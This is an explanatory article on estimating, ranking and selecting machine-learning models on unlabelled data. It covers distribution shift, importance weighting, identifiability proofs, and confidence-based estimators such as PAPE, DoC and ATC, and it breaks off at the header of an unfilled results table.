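# Predicting and ranking model performance on a dataset without labels

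## The task and the information available

Label-free performance prediction means estimating how well a machine-learning model will do on a dataset without having the correct answers. Usually the goal is to choose among several models. Normally, people would label a sample of the data with the correct answers and count how often each model is right. Label-free methods use indirect evidence instead, such as how confident the models are, how often they agree with one another, or how well they did on other datasets.

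A hospital laboratory might have ten thousand photographs of stained tissue and a list of nine tissue types, but no pathologist with time to sort the photographs. Dozens of published models could sort them immediately, some built for general images and others, such as PLIP and CONCH, for pathology. *One Stone, Three Birds* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models of both kinds on natural, satellite and pathology images and found that the strongest model changed from dataset to dataset, so a model's speciality and average benchmark score are not enough to choose by. A laboratory still planning its study has even less information, because it has the list of tissue types but no photographs.

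The number of candidate models keeps growing. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, counted over 1.9 million downloadable models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. A snapshot of the same site in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) contains 2,942,466. Most of these have nothing to do with tissue, but a shortlist for one task can still include dozens of models.

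### The basic terms

A pre-trained model is one that its developer has already trained on a large body of data and that others can run unchanged. The model zoo is the set of pre-trained models the user has to choose from. A label is the correct answer for one input, here the true tissue type of one photograph. A model's accuracy on a dataset is the share of inputs it gets right. The target dataset is the new one, for which the user has no labels. A source dataset has labels, so the models' accuracy on it is known or easy to measure.

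Many of the methods concern vision-language models (VLMs), which turn both images and texts into vectors in one shared space. Such a model can classify images into categories that nobody trained it on, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class name, the model computes a vector for each text and for the image, and the class whose text vector lies closest to the image vector is the answer. To get probabilities, as Xu and colleagues set out, the model takes the cosine similarity between the image vector z and each text vector t, multiplies it by a scaling factor s, and normalises:

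probability of class k = exp(s · cos(z, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(z, tⱼ))

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Confidence depends on the scaling factor s as well as on the image. Suppose there are two classes, and an image's similarities to them are 0.30 and 0.25. The model chooses the first class whether s is 100 or 20, but its confidence is 0.99 with s = 100 and 0.73 with s = 20.

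A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 90% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are correct. If a model were calibrated on the target dataset, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, apart from random variation, and estimating accuracy would be trivial. Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the source data and the target data, can break calibration. The inputs may differ because the laboratory bought a new microscope. The mix of labels may differ because one clinic sees more tumours than another. The relation between inputs and labels may also differ, for example when pathologists redraw the line between two grades of disease and the same image gets a new label. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, point out that many calibration techniques struggle to keep confidence and accuracy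 aligned under such shifts.

### Estimating, ranking and selecting

The question "How good are these models on my data?" can refer to three tasks. Accuracy estimation predicts the share of target inputs that a model gets right. Model ranking predicts the order of the models by target accuracy, without necessarily estimating the accuracy of each one. Model selection chooses one model to use. A hospital needs an accuracy estimate to decide whether to automate the sorting at all. Once it has decided to automate, it mostly needs to know which model to use.

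Researchers score accuracy estimates by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between predicted and true accuracy. One common score for rankings is top-5 recall, the share of the five most accurate models that appear in the predicted top five. With 43 models, a random order would score about 0.12 on average.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of model pairs predicted in the right order minus the number predicted in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect order. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the model with the higher predicted score is actually better in a fraction (τ + 1)/2 of pairs. A value of 0.2 therefore means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Published values are not always comparable, because there are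 several versions of the measure. *LogME* uses one that gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes another that includes only models in both the predicted and the true top five, and is set to zero when there are fewer than three such models.

Selection has its own measure, simple regret, which is the accuracy of the best available model minus the accuracy of the chosen model. A regret of 0.02 means that the chosen model gives two fewer correct answers per hundred than the best one.

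An invented example shows how much these measures can disagree. Three models have true accuracies of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, and two methods predict these accuracies.

| | True accuracy | Method 1 predicts | Method 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| MAE | | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Kendall's correlation | | 0.33 | 1 |
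| Model chosen | | B | A |
| Simple regret | | 0.02 | 0 |

Method 1 has a tenth of Method 2's MAE but picks the wrong model. Method 2's estimates are far off, but by the same amount for every model, so it ranks the models correctly and picks the right one. (Top-5 recall is uninformative with only three models.) Whether Method 2 is useful depends on the request. A hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 0.75 would reject Model A based on Method 2's estimates, although Model A meets the standard.

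If every prediction is within e of the true value, the regret is at most 2e, because at worst the best model is underestimated by e and the chosen one is overestimated by e. Method 1's largest error is 0.03, so its regret is at most 0.06. This limit depends on the largest error, not the average. In a zoo of forty models, the MAE can be low even when one model is greatly overestimated, and that kind of error can get a model chosen. Low regret doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, since regret can be zero with errors of any size. Ranking quality is also an imperfect guide to how good the chosen model is, and for that reason Kwon and colleagues argue for judging selection methods by regret.

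All four measures require the true accuracies. Kay and colleagues note that researchers can compute regret only in a benchmark, where they have the labels and hide them from the method. The laboratory cannot check how well a method did on its ten thousand photographs, so it has to rely on the method's record on other datasets, and on those datasets resembling its own.

### What a method has to work with

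Methods differ most in the information they require, and the information available to a user usually rules out most of them before their quality needs to be compared.

In one common situation, the user has unlabelled target inputs, can run the models on them, and also has labelled source data, often the data on which the developer tested the model. Anyone who operates a model after release may be in this position. Deng and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which encounter night, rain and unusual traffic that would be too expensive to label in full. Radar detectors are another example, because their surroundings change over time. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a method that uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference estimated the detector's error rate mostly to within 0.1. That is probably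 accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a slow decline.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one standard use of the labelled source data, called importance weighting. It weights each source example by the frequency of its kind of input in the target data divided by the frequency in the source. Suppose dark images make up 10% of the source and 40% of the target, and a model gets 90% of light images and 60% of dark ones right. Its source accuracy is 87%. Counting each dark image four times and each light one two-thirds of a time gives an estimate of 78% for the target. The estimate is right only if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both datasets, so that dark images, for example, are as hard in the target as in the source. Most methods for this situation make this assumption, and some assumption is unavoidable.

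Labelled source data are sometimes missing. Xu and colleagues use only unlabelled target images, the class names and the models. A method in this setting has to do without whatever it would have learned from source labels, such as how over-confident a given model tends to be, or infer it from the other models.

A laboratory that is still planning has even less information. In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) consider a user who supplies only a short description of the task and a list of class names, as if typing into a search bar. A method must then rank vision-language models (VLMs) and predict their accuracies without seeing any target images. They chose this setting because many users lack the money or skill to collect and label a test set and run every model on it. The method also has a table of past scores, which in their benchmark covers 35 models on 23 datasets. It can run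 the models on text too, so written captions could replace the missing images.

In *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe that users can often get a few unlabelled images even when a proper dataset is unavailable. Their method combines those images with the models' rankings on other datasets, and they tested it on 48 VLMs and 21 datasets. Results from methods like this are not directly comparable with results from methods that use only text, because the images provide extra information.

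In the remaining situation, which is common, someone knows how other models scored on the target dataset. For example, a leaderboard may list fifty models' scores on a test whose organisers keep the answers private, and the developer of another model may want to know roughly where it would place before paying for a full run. The other models' scores show how hard the dataset is, which is difficult to guess from class names. Zohar and colleagues exclude this information from their benchmark. For ranking, a method may use every model's scores on every dataset except the target. For predicting one model's accuracy, they also withhold that model's scores on all the other datasets. Prediction with leaderboard scores for the target is therefore an easier task than theirs, so the errors are not directly comparable.

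### One model on many datasets, or many models on one

Deng and colleagues also distinguish between dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. In dataset-centric evaluation, which is the radar operator's problem, there is one fixed model and many unlabelled datasets, and the aim is to tell which datasets the model does well on. In model-centric evaluation, which is the hospital's problem, there are many models and one unlabelled dataset.

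A score can track one model's accuracy across datasets but fail to rank several models on the same dataset, so success at the first task is only weak evidence of success at the second. Deng and colleagues tested average confidence on both tasks, using versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each of three fixed models, they compared average confidence with accuracy across many altered versions of the test set, and a straight line accounted for between 82% and 93% of the variation in accuracy. They then compared 65 models on a single version with heavy noise added. The rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy (Spearman's, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.05, so the more confident models were barely more likely to be the more accurate ones. On a cleaner test set, CIFAR-10.1, the correlation was 0.83. A plausible explanation is that one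 model's over-confidence changes in a fairly regular way as the data get harder, while different models are over-confident to different degrees.

### Neighbouring problems that do need labels

Two other lines of research have similar names. One studies transferability measures, such as LEEP and LogME. These also score each pre-trained model on a target dataset without training it there, but they need the dataset's labels. Papers on label-free selection often cite them as related work.

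*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) uses target labels in two of the three steps of its calculation. The first step runs the model on every target input to get probabilities over the classes that the model originally learned. A model trained on everyday objects might describe a tissue sample as part coral and part honeycomb. The second step uses the true target labels to estimate how often each original class goes with each target class, so "honeycomb" may turn out to indicate fat tissue. The third step uses these estimates to convert the original class probabilities into target class probabilities, then averages the log-probabilities given to the true labels. LogME also requires labels, but it uses the model's internal feature vectors instead of the original classes. It calculates how probable the target labels are under a linear model built on those features, averaged over all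 possible weights.

The two measures also predict how well a model will do after further training on the target task, rather than its zero-shot performance. A model with excellent features but poorly matched image and text vectors could score highly on LogME and still do badly at zero-shot classification.

The other related task is active model selection, in which the user labels a small part of the target dataset and an algorithm chooses which part. Active testing is similar, but uses the labels to estimate the performance of one model. CODA, an active model selection method by Kay and colleagues, selects the inputs whose labels are estimated to be most informative about which model is best, and an expert labels them. On 26 selection tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80%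 of the time. Earlier methods often needed several hundred or several thousand labels.

Those numbers set a demanding standard for label-free selection, since a pathologist could label 25 photographs in a short sitting. They are less relevant to estimating accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.80, an estimate from 25 randomly chosen labeled inputs has a standard error of 0.08. CODA does not choose its inputs at random, so the unadjusted share of correct answers among them could be off by more than that.

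## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

Suppose the hospital laboratory only wants to separate tumours from healthy tissue, and uses a classifier that answers "tumour" whenever a photograph contains a dark patch. Half of the source photographs show tumours. Dark patches appear in 90% of the tumour photographs and 30% of the healthy ones, so the classifier is right on 80% of the source photographs. Overall, 60% of the source photographs have a patch, compared with 84% of the target photographs. The laboratory wants to know the classifier's accuracy on the target.

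The model's accuracy on the target depends on why dark patches became more common. If a technician chooses which photographs to send and favours those with patches, then 75% of the target photographs with a patch would show tumours and 87.5% of those without one would show healthy tissue, as in the source. The accuracy would be 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

The target photographs may instead come from a clinic that sees more tumours. Tumours would still have patches 90% of the time and healthy tissue 30% of the time, so the share of tumours, q, would satisfy 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, which gives q = 0.9. The accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

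Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Collecting more target photographs wouldn't help, because they would only show more precisely how often patches appear. The laboratory can't even tell whether the classifier does better or worse than its original 80%.

### Covariate shift and label shift

The technician's choice is an example of covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The clinic with more tumours is an example of label shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the probability of each input given the label stays the same. With pₛ for probabilities in the source, pₜ for probabilities in the target, x for the input and y for the label:

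covariate shift: pₜ(y | x) = pₛ(y | x)

label shift: pₜ(x | y) = pₛ(x | y)

Under either assumption, importance weighting gives the target accuracy of any classifier f:

target accuracy = average over source examples of w · [1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0]

The weight w should be the frequency of that combination of input and label in the target, divided by its frequency in the source. Nobody can compute this directly without target labels, but each assumption cancels the unknown part. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give the results:

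covariate shift: w = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

label shift: w = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y)

In the tumour example, the two sets of weights are very different.

| Source photographs | Share of source | Classifier right? | Weight under covariate shift | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, tumour | 0.45 | Yes | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Patch, healthy | 0.15 | No | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| No patch, tumour | 0.05 | No | 0.4 | 1.8 |
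| No patch, healthy | 0.35 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Estimated target accuracy | | | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Under covariate shift, a user can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Under label shift, the user must infer the target's mix of labels from its inputs, as in the equation for q. Garg and colleagues mention two techniques for this. One matches averages, much like that equation, and the other finds the mix that makes the target inputs most probable. Given enough data, the second technique finds the right mix if no class's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others'. This condition would fail, for example, if tumours and healthy tissue had patches equally often, because the frequency of patches would then be the same however many tumours there were.

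Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. No mix of tumours and healthy tissue could produce patches in 95% of photographs, because even among tumours only 90% have them. Covariate shift is compatible with any frequency of patches, so the laboratory would have to justify assuming it from what it knows about how the photographs were selected. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) uses a different assumption, which allows the labels and a few input features to change together, and includes a proof that the available data still determine performance.

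### The identifiability result

Garg and colleagues proved that some such assumption is necessary. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the user knows the source distribution of inputs and labels exactly, as well as the target distribution of inputs. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with this knowledge. The proposition states that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the target's label probabilities given the inputs, pₜ(y | x), are identifiable.

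The easy direction of the proof is that the user can calculate any classifier's accuracy if only one set of label probabilities is possible.

For the other direction, suppose two sets of label probabilities are possible, and they differ on some inputs that occur in the target. With two classes, 0 and 1, one can build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever class 1 is more likely under the first set than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier has a higher error under the first set on every input where the two sets differ, so its overall error is also higher under the first set. The user cannot tell which overall error is the true one.

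In the tumour example, tumours are more likely under label shift than under covariate shift, both with a patch (96% against 75%) and without one (56% against 12.5%). The proof's classifier would therefore always answer "healthy", and its accuracy would be 10% under label shift and 35% under covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Someone who knew pₜ(y | x) could give each input its most probable label and would have little need for the candidate models.

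The proof relies on being free to choose the classifier. For a particular classifier, the differences between two sets of label probabilities might cancel out, so its accuracy could be identifiable even though the label probabilities are not. A method could therefore assume something about the model instead of the shift, for instance that the model's confidence stays calibrated on the target. But unlabelled data can't fully justify such an assumption either.

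It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). This includes average thresholded confidence, the method Garg and colleagues propose. They illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions differ between source and target. The same target inputs could result from covariate shift or label shift, and a method that estimates the error correctly for one will get it wrong for the other.

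Their claim that the two errors differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. A classifier that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 have errors that add up to 1 under either assumption. So if covariate shift implies a higher error than label shift for one of them, it implies a lower error for the other. Moving a cut-off gradually from one extreme to the other therefore passes through a classifier whose error is the same under both assumptions. The corollary still holds, because one classifier with two possible errors is enough to make a method fail.

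Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved related results about learning. Their learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and must produce a classifier for the target. Ben-David and colleagues construct two possible worlds with the same source labels but opposite labels for every target input. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The same construction is just as bad for accuracy estimation, since a classifier with 90% accuracy in one world has 10% in the other.

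### Whether ranking needs less

A user who only wants the better of two models might hope to avoid these problems. Let d be the share of target inputs on which models A and B give different answers. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. Among the disputed inputs, let a be the share of all inputs on which only A is right, and b the share on which only B is right. Then:

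accuracy of A − accuracy of B = a − b, with a + b ≤ d

The two accuracies therefore differ by at most d. This bound holds under any distribution shift, and the user can measure d without labels. If a model disagrees with each of the others on at most 4% of the inputs, choosing it gives a regret of at most four percentage points relative to the best model in the zoo. The bound is often too loose to be useful, because two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on as much as 40% of inputs. Methods that train a critic to disagree with a model start from the same idea.

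Unlabelled inputs do not determine which of two models is more accurate. For any set of labels under which model A is more accurate than model B, there is another under which B leads by the same margin. To get it, we change the label to the other model's answer on every input where exactly one model is right. This leaves the inputs and both models' outputs unchanged.

The ranking of two models can reverse between two ordinary assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. The patch classifier and one that always answers "tumour" disagree only on photographs without a patch, which are 16% of the target. The patch classifier is more accurate under covariate shift (77% to 65%) but less accurate under label shift (88% to 90%). The laboratory's choice of model therefore depends on why it thinks patches became more common.

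Ranking still needs less information than accuracy estimation. The patch classifier is the better of the two if more than half of the target photographs without a patch show healthy tissue. The laboratory doesn't need to know the exact share or anything about the photographs with patches. If it can label a few photographs, it should choose ones on which the classifiers disagree.

### Estimating accuracy under covariate shift

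If we assume covariate shift, performance estimation can work well on suitable data. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) introduced Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. PAPE is designed for binary classifiers on tabular data, such as customer records or census forms.

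PAPE corrects a calibration problem that covariate shift causes. For example, a model might give a tumour probability of 0.8 to photographs of a certain kind, whether sharp or blurred, when 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones show tumours. If two-thirds of these photographs are sharp in the source data, the score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated there. If two-thirds are blurred in the target data, the correct probability there is 0.7. Sharp and blurred photographs are each as likely to show tumours as before, but their proportions have changed and the model gives both the same score.

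The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If h(x) is the probability it gives to "target", the weight of a source example is (nₛ/nₜ) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)), where nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of source and target inputs.
2. Using the labelled source examples with these weights, learn a function that converts the model's score into the probability of class 1.
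3. Apply the function to the model's scores on the target. For each input, count the converted probability if the model answered 1, and one minus that probability if it answered 0. The average is the estimated accuracy.

Importance weighting and PAPE use the same weights, but importance weighting averages ones and zeros for right and wrong answers, while PAPE averages probabilities, which vary less. Białek and colleagues show that PAPE's variance is never higher than that of importance weighting when there is no shift and the model is calibrated. They could not prove this for shifts in general.

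PAPE's error is provably at most the calibration error of the converted scores on the target, apart from random variation due to the finite sample. This calibration error is the gap between the converted score and the true frequency of class 1, averaged over the target inputs. If the gap averages 0.02, the accuracy estimate is off by at most two percentage points. Measuring the gap requires target labels, so the user can't calculate this bound. The bound depends on the covariate shift assumption holding and on the first two steps having gone well.

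Białek and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using five prediction tasks, including income and employment, in all 50 states. They trained five types of model on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the labelled source, and estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 data in chunks of 2,000 rows. After removing cases with too little data or a model that was worse than random, they had 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,557 chunks.

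Errors are reported in standard errors, the typical random variation in accuracy between samples of 2,000 rows. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The tests also included eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with larger shifts that need not be covariate shifts.

| Average error in estimated accuracy, in standard errors | Census data | TableShift |
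|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| PAPE without the weights | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.59 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.52 |

If accuracy on the census data had been stable apart from chance, assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.8. The actual error was twice that, so accuracy changed significantly. PAPE's advantage over importance weighting is consistent but small, less than a tenth of a percentage point for a model with 80% accuracy, but it is larger when accuracy changes a lot. For changes within two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough. In a separate test on one dataset, with a different performance measure, smaller chunks worsened importance weighting's estimates the most.

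The TableShift results are encouraging because the covariate shift assumption may not hold there. However, Białek and colleagues fitted the estimators on labelled data from both the original and the shifted populations. A hospital with no labels from the new population would have a harder task.

It's also unclear how much of this carries over to photographs. Estimating the weights takes more data as the number of input features grows, and Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best when there are few. A census record has perhaps a dozen features, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. One could use a model's feature vector instead of the pixels, but that requires a different assumption, that the label probabilities given that vector stay the same.

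### Population changes and data faults together

A faulty scanner could also explain the extra dark patches. If it added a patch to 60% of the photographs that should have none, patches would appear in 84% of the target photographs, as before, but half of the photographs would still show tumours. The classifier's accuracy would be 62%, well below what either covariate shift or label shift implies.

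A fault like this breaks covariate shift in the recorded data, because a patch is now weaker evidence of a tumour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. Customers who rarely listen are more likely to cancel. If a database error records active customers as having no activity, importance weighting treats them as people who really stopped listening, and overestimates how many will cancel.

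The researchers simulated both situations and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. When listening habits really changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the database error caused the shift, importance weighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change. By contrast, optimal transport, which pairs target inputs with source examples and assumes that the labels stayed the same while the inputs moved, was off by 0.05 for the database error and 0.41 for the real change in habits.

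Their own method reproduces both changes on the labelled source data. It uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether a database lookup succeeded, to identify what went wrong and how often. It then damages the source data in the same way. For example, if half of the target's lookups failed, it removes the corresponding values from half of the source rows. To represent the change in population, it applies importance weights calculated only from features that the fault did not affect. Finally, it runs the model on the altered source data and compares the predictions with the known labels. For the faulty scanner, this would mean adding patches to 60% of the patch-free source photographs, which gives the correct 62%.

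On twelve TableShift datasets with simulated missing values, the method's accuracy estimates had an average error of 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting, 3.38 for assuming no change and 5.79 for optimal transport. Both parts of the method reduced the error, which was 2.54 when it reproduced only the population change and 2.69 when it reproduced only the fault. However, assuming no change gave a more accurate estimate of the F1 score on a loan-default dataset with missing values.

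These tests favoured the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the user had identified them correctly. When they combined four faults and specified only some of them to the method, its error fell as they specified more. In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and the share of customers cancelling had nearly doubled from the week before. The researchers did not establish the cause. A change in how likely the same kind of customer is to cancel would produce such a miss, because neither part of the method represents that change.

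### Inputs outside the range of the source data

Methods that reweight source data need source examples of every kind of input that occurs in the target. If a kind of input never occurs in the source, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help with these inputs, because the source has no label probability for them to carry over to the target.

Ben-David and colleagues give an extreme example in which evenly spaced points on a line alternate between source and target. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both datasets, so none can have two different label probabilities. The two sets of inputs are also almost identical by the paper's distance measure. Yet a classifier that always predicts 0 has perfect accuracy on the source and zero accuracy on the target.

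Real photographs are in a similar position, because two photographs almost never have identical pixels. In practice, covariate shift methods therefore also rely on the assumption that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. This assumption is usually reasonable for photographs from the same microscope, but less so for photographs of samples with a stain absent from the source data.

A little overlap between the source and target may not be enough either. If a kind of photograph makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, each source photograph of that kind gets a weight of 100. In a source of 2,000 photographs, about two would be of that kind, and those two would determine a tenth of the estimate.

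The software may not warn the user when a target dataset contains unfamiliar inputs. PAPE still produces an estimate, because the model gives those inputs scores and PAPE converts the scores using a mapping fitted on other inputs. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes a check that flags target inputs too far from the expected training distribution, where a model's confidence may no longer be calibrated.

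The share of unfamiliar inputs also gives a range for the accuracy. If 10% of the target photographs are unlike anything in the source, and the model's estimated accuracy on the rest is 80%, its overall accuracy could range from 72% if it gets all the unfamiliar ones wrong to 82% if it gets them all right. The laboratory still has to decide how different a photograph must be to count as unfamiliar.

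## Estimating accuracy from a model's outputs and features

Importance weighting struggles with photographs because it has to compare thousands of pixels. Several other methods use the model's outputs instead. The laboratory runs each candidate model on its ten thousand photographs to get a probability for every tissue type on each one, and the methods estimate accuracy from these probabilities. Each method assumes that some property of the outputs carries over from the source to the target. The laboratory can't fully check this assumption, because unlabelled data alone don't determine accuracy.

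### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If cᵢ is the highest class probability for target input i, then:

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024), Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues proved that a model's average confidence is, on average, equal to its accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target data. With n inputs, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points for 100 inputs and half a point for 10,000. If the model is perfectly calibrated, average confidence is a less noisy estimate of long-run accuracy than the fraction of correct answers found by labelling the same inputs, because probabilities vary less than ones and zeros.

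The proof also leads to an error range. If each answer is independently right with probability cᵢ, the number of right answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which gives a 95% interval for the accuracy. In simulations with calibrated confidences and batches of 100 to 500 inputs, Kivimäki and colleagues found that these intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as they should. But the intervals only allow for chance. If a model is overconfident by ten points, more data will make the interval narrower, but it will still be centered about ten points too high.

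Neural networks are often overconfident. When Garg and colleagues tested one on satellite images from new years and regions, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 33.5 percentage points. A standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores (its logits) by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Any T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. The user chooses T so that confidence matches accuracy on the labelled source data. On the satellite images, temperature scaling cut the error to 12.8 points. The estimate was still poor, evidently because the best T for the source data was not the best for the target data.

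### Difference of confidences

Suppose a model classifies 80% of the source photographs correctly with an average confidence of 0.90, and its average confidence on the target is 0.82. Using average confidence as the estimate gives a target accuracy of 82%, which is higher than the source accuracy even though the model's confidence is lower on the target.

Difference of confidences (DoC) instead subtracts the drop in confidence from the source accuracy:

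estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

In the example, this gives 0.80 − (0.90 − 0.82) = 0.72. The estimate is right if the model is exactly as overconfident on the target as on the source, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy by ten points.

If the model's overconfidence is gₛ on the source and gₜ on the target, the error of average confidence is gₜ and the error of DoC is gₜ − gₛ. DoC is therefore better whenever gₜ has the same sign as gₛ and is more than half as large. This condition is weaker than the one Kivimäki and colleagues give, which is that an overconfident model must become even more overconfident. For example, if overconfidence falls from ten points on the source to eight on the target, average confidence is off by eight points and DoC by two. DoC does worse if the model is well calibrated on the target, because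 it still corrects for the overconfidence measured on the source.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, doesn't treat confidences as probabilities at all. It has three steps:

1. Choose a score that is higher when the model is surer. This can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy, Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which also takes the probabilities of the other classes into account.
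2. Find the threshold t for which the share of source examples scoring below t equals the model's error rate on the source.
3. Take the share of target inputs scoring below t as the estimated error rate on the target.

If source accuracy is 80%, the threshold is set so that 20% of the source examples score below it. With 2,000 source photographs, it falls between the 400th and 401st lowest confidence scores. If 35% of the target photographs score below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Average confidence gave 82% for this model and DoC gave 72%, and the unlabelled photographs can't be used to tell which of the three estimates is closest to the true accuracy.

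The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the source, some mistakes score above it and equally many correct answers score below it, so they cancel out. On the target, the error of the estimate is:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of inputs that are wrong but above t − share that are right but below t

ATC therefore works if the target data still has as many wrong predictions scoring above the threshold as correct ones scoring below it. It can work even when the model is very overconfident, because any change to the scores that preserves their order also preserves the estimate. For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't affect ATC when there are only two classes. With more classes, it can change the order of the inputs' scores, and therefore the estimate.

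### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues proved that the balance holds in a simple artificial case. For example, a classifier might separate tumours from healthy tissue by adding up two clues. The genuine clue always points to the right answer, and its strength is spread evenly between 1 and 11. The unreliable clue has a strength of 5 and points to the right answer on most source photographs, perhaps because the clinic that sends most of the tumours uses a different slide mount. The classifier gives the answer that the total supports, and its confidence rises with the size of the total.

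When the clues agree, the total is at least 6 and the answer is right. When they conflict, the classifier is wrong if the genuine clue is weaker than 5, which happens on 40% of the conflicting photographs. ATC sets the threshold at a total of 2. Conflicting photographs whose genuine clue is between 3 and 7 fall below it, and they also make up 40% of the conflicting photographs. Half of the mistakes are above the threshold, but an equal number of correct answers are below it.

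If the clues conflict on 10% of the source photographs, the source accuracy is 96%. If they conflict on half of the target photographs, the accuracy drops to 80%. ATC also estimates 80%, because 40% of that half, or 20% of all target photographs, fall below the threshold. Changing how many photographs have conflicting clues doesn't change the mix within that group, so ATC's estimate is guaranteed to match the accuracy for any share of them, apart from random error in choosing the threshold from a finite source dataset.

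The guarantee can fail when the range of the inputs changes. Suppose fainter staining limits the genuine clue to strengths between 1 and 6. The classifier is now wrong on 80% of the conflicting photographs, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold. If half of the photographs are conflicting, the true accuracy is 60% and ATC's estimate is 70%. The mistakes above the threshold remain, but the fainter staining has removed many of the correct answers below it that used to balance them. In this example, a milder change, to a range of 1 to 7, would have left the estimate accurate.

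ATC can also be wrong when average confidence is right. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model by generating a mix of high, middling and low confidences and making each answer right with probability equal to its confidence. As they shifted the mix towards lower confidences, average confidence remained correct on average, while ATC increasingly underestimated the accuracy. Their settings imply a threshold at a confidence of about 0.80 and, on the fully shifted data, an ATC estimate of about 81% when the true accuracy is 84%. ATC counts an answer with confidence 0.6 as wrong, although it has a 60% chance of being right. On the original data, ATC offsets this error by counting confident mistakes as right, but the shifted data have nearly twice as many middling answers, so the two errors no longer cancel.

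Average confidence is therefore the better choice for a model that is close to calibrated on the target, though a good fit on the source doesn't guarantee good calibration on the target.

### How ATC did in its first tests

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets, using target labels only to check the estimates. The table gives the estimates' average error in percentage points for some of these datasets. These results use temperature scaling on the source and negative entropy as ATC's score.

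| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
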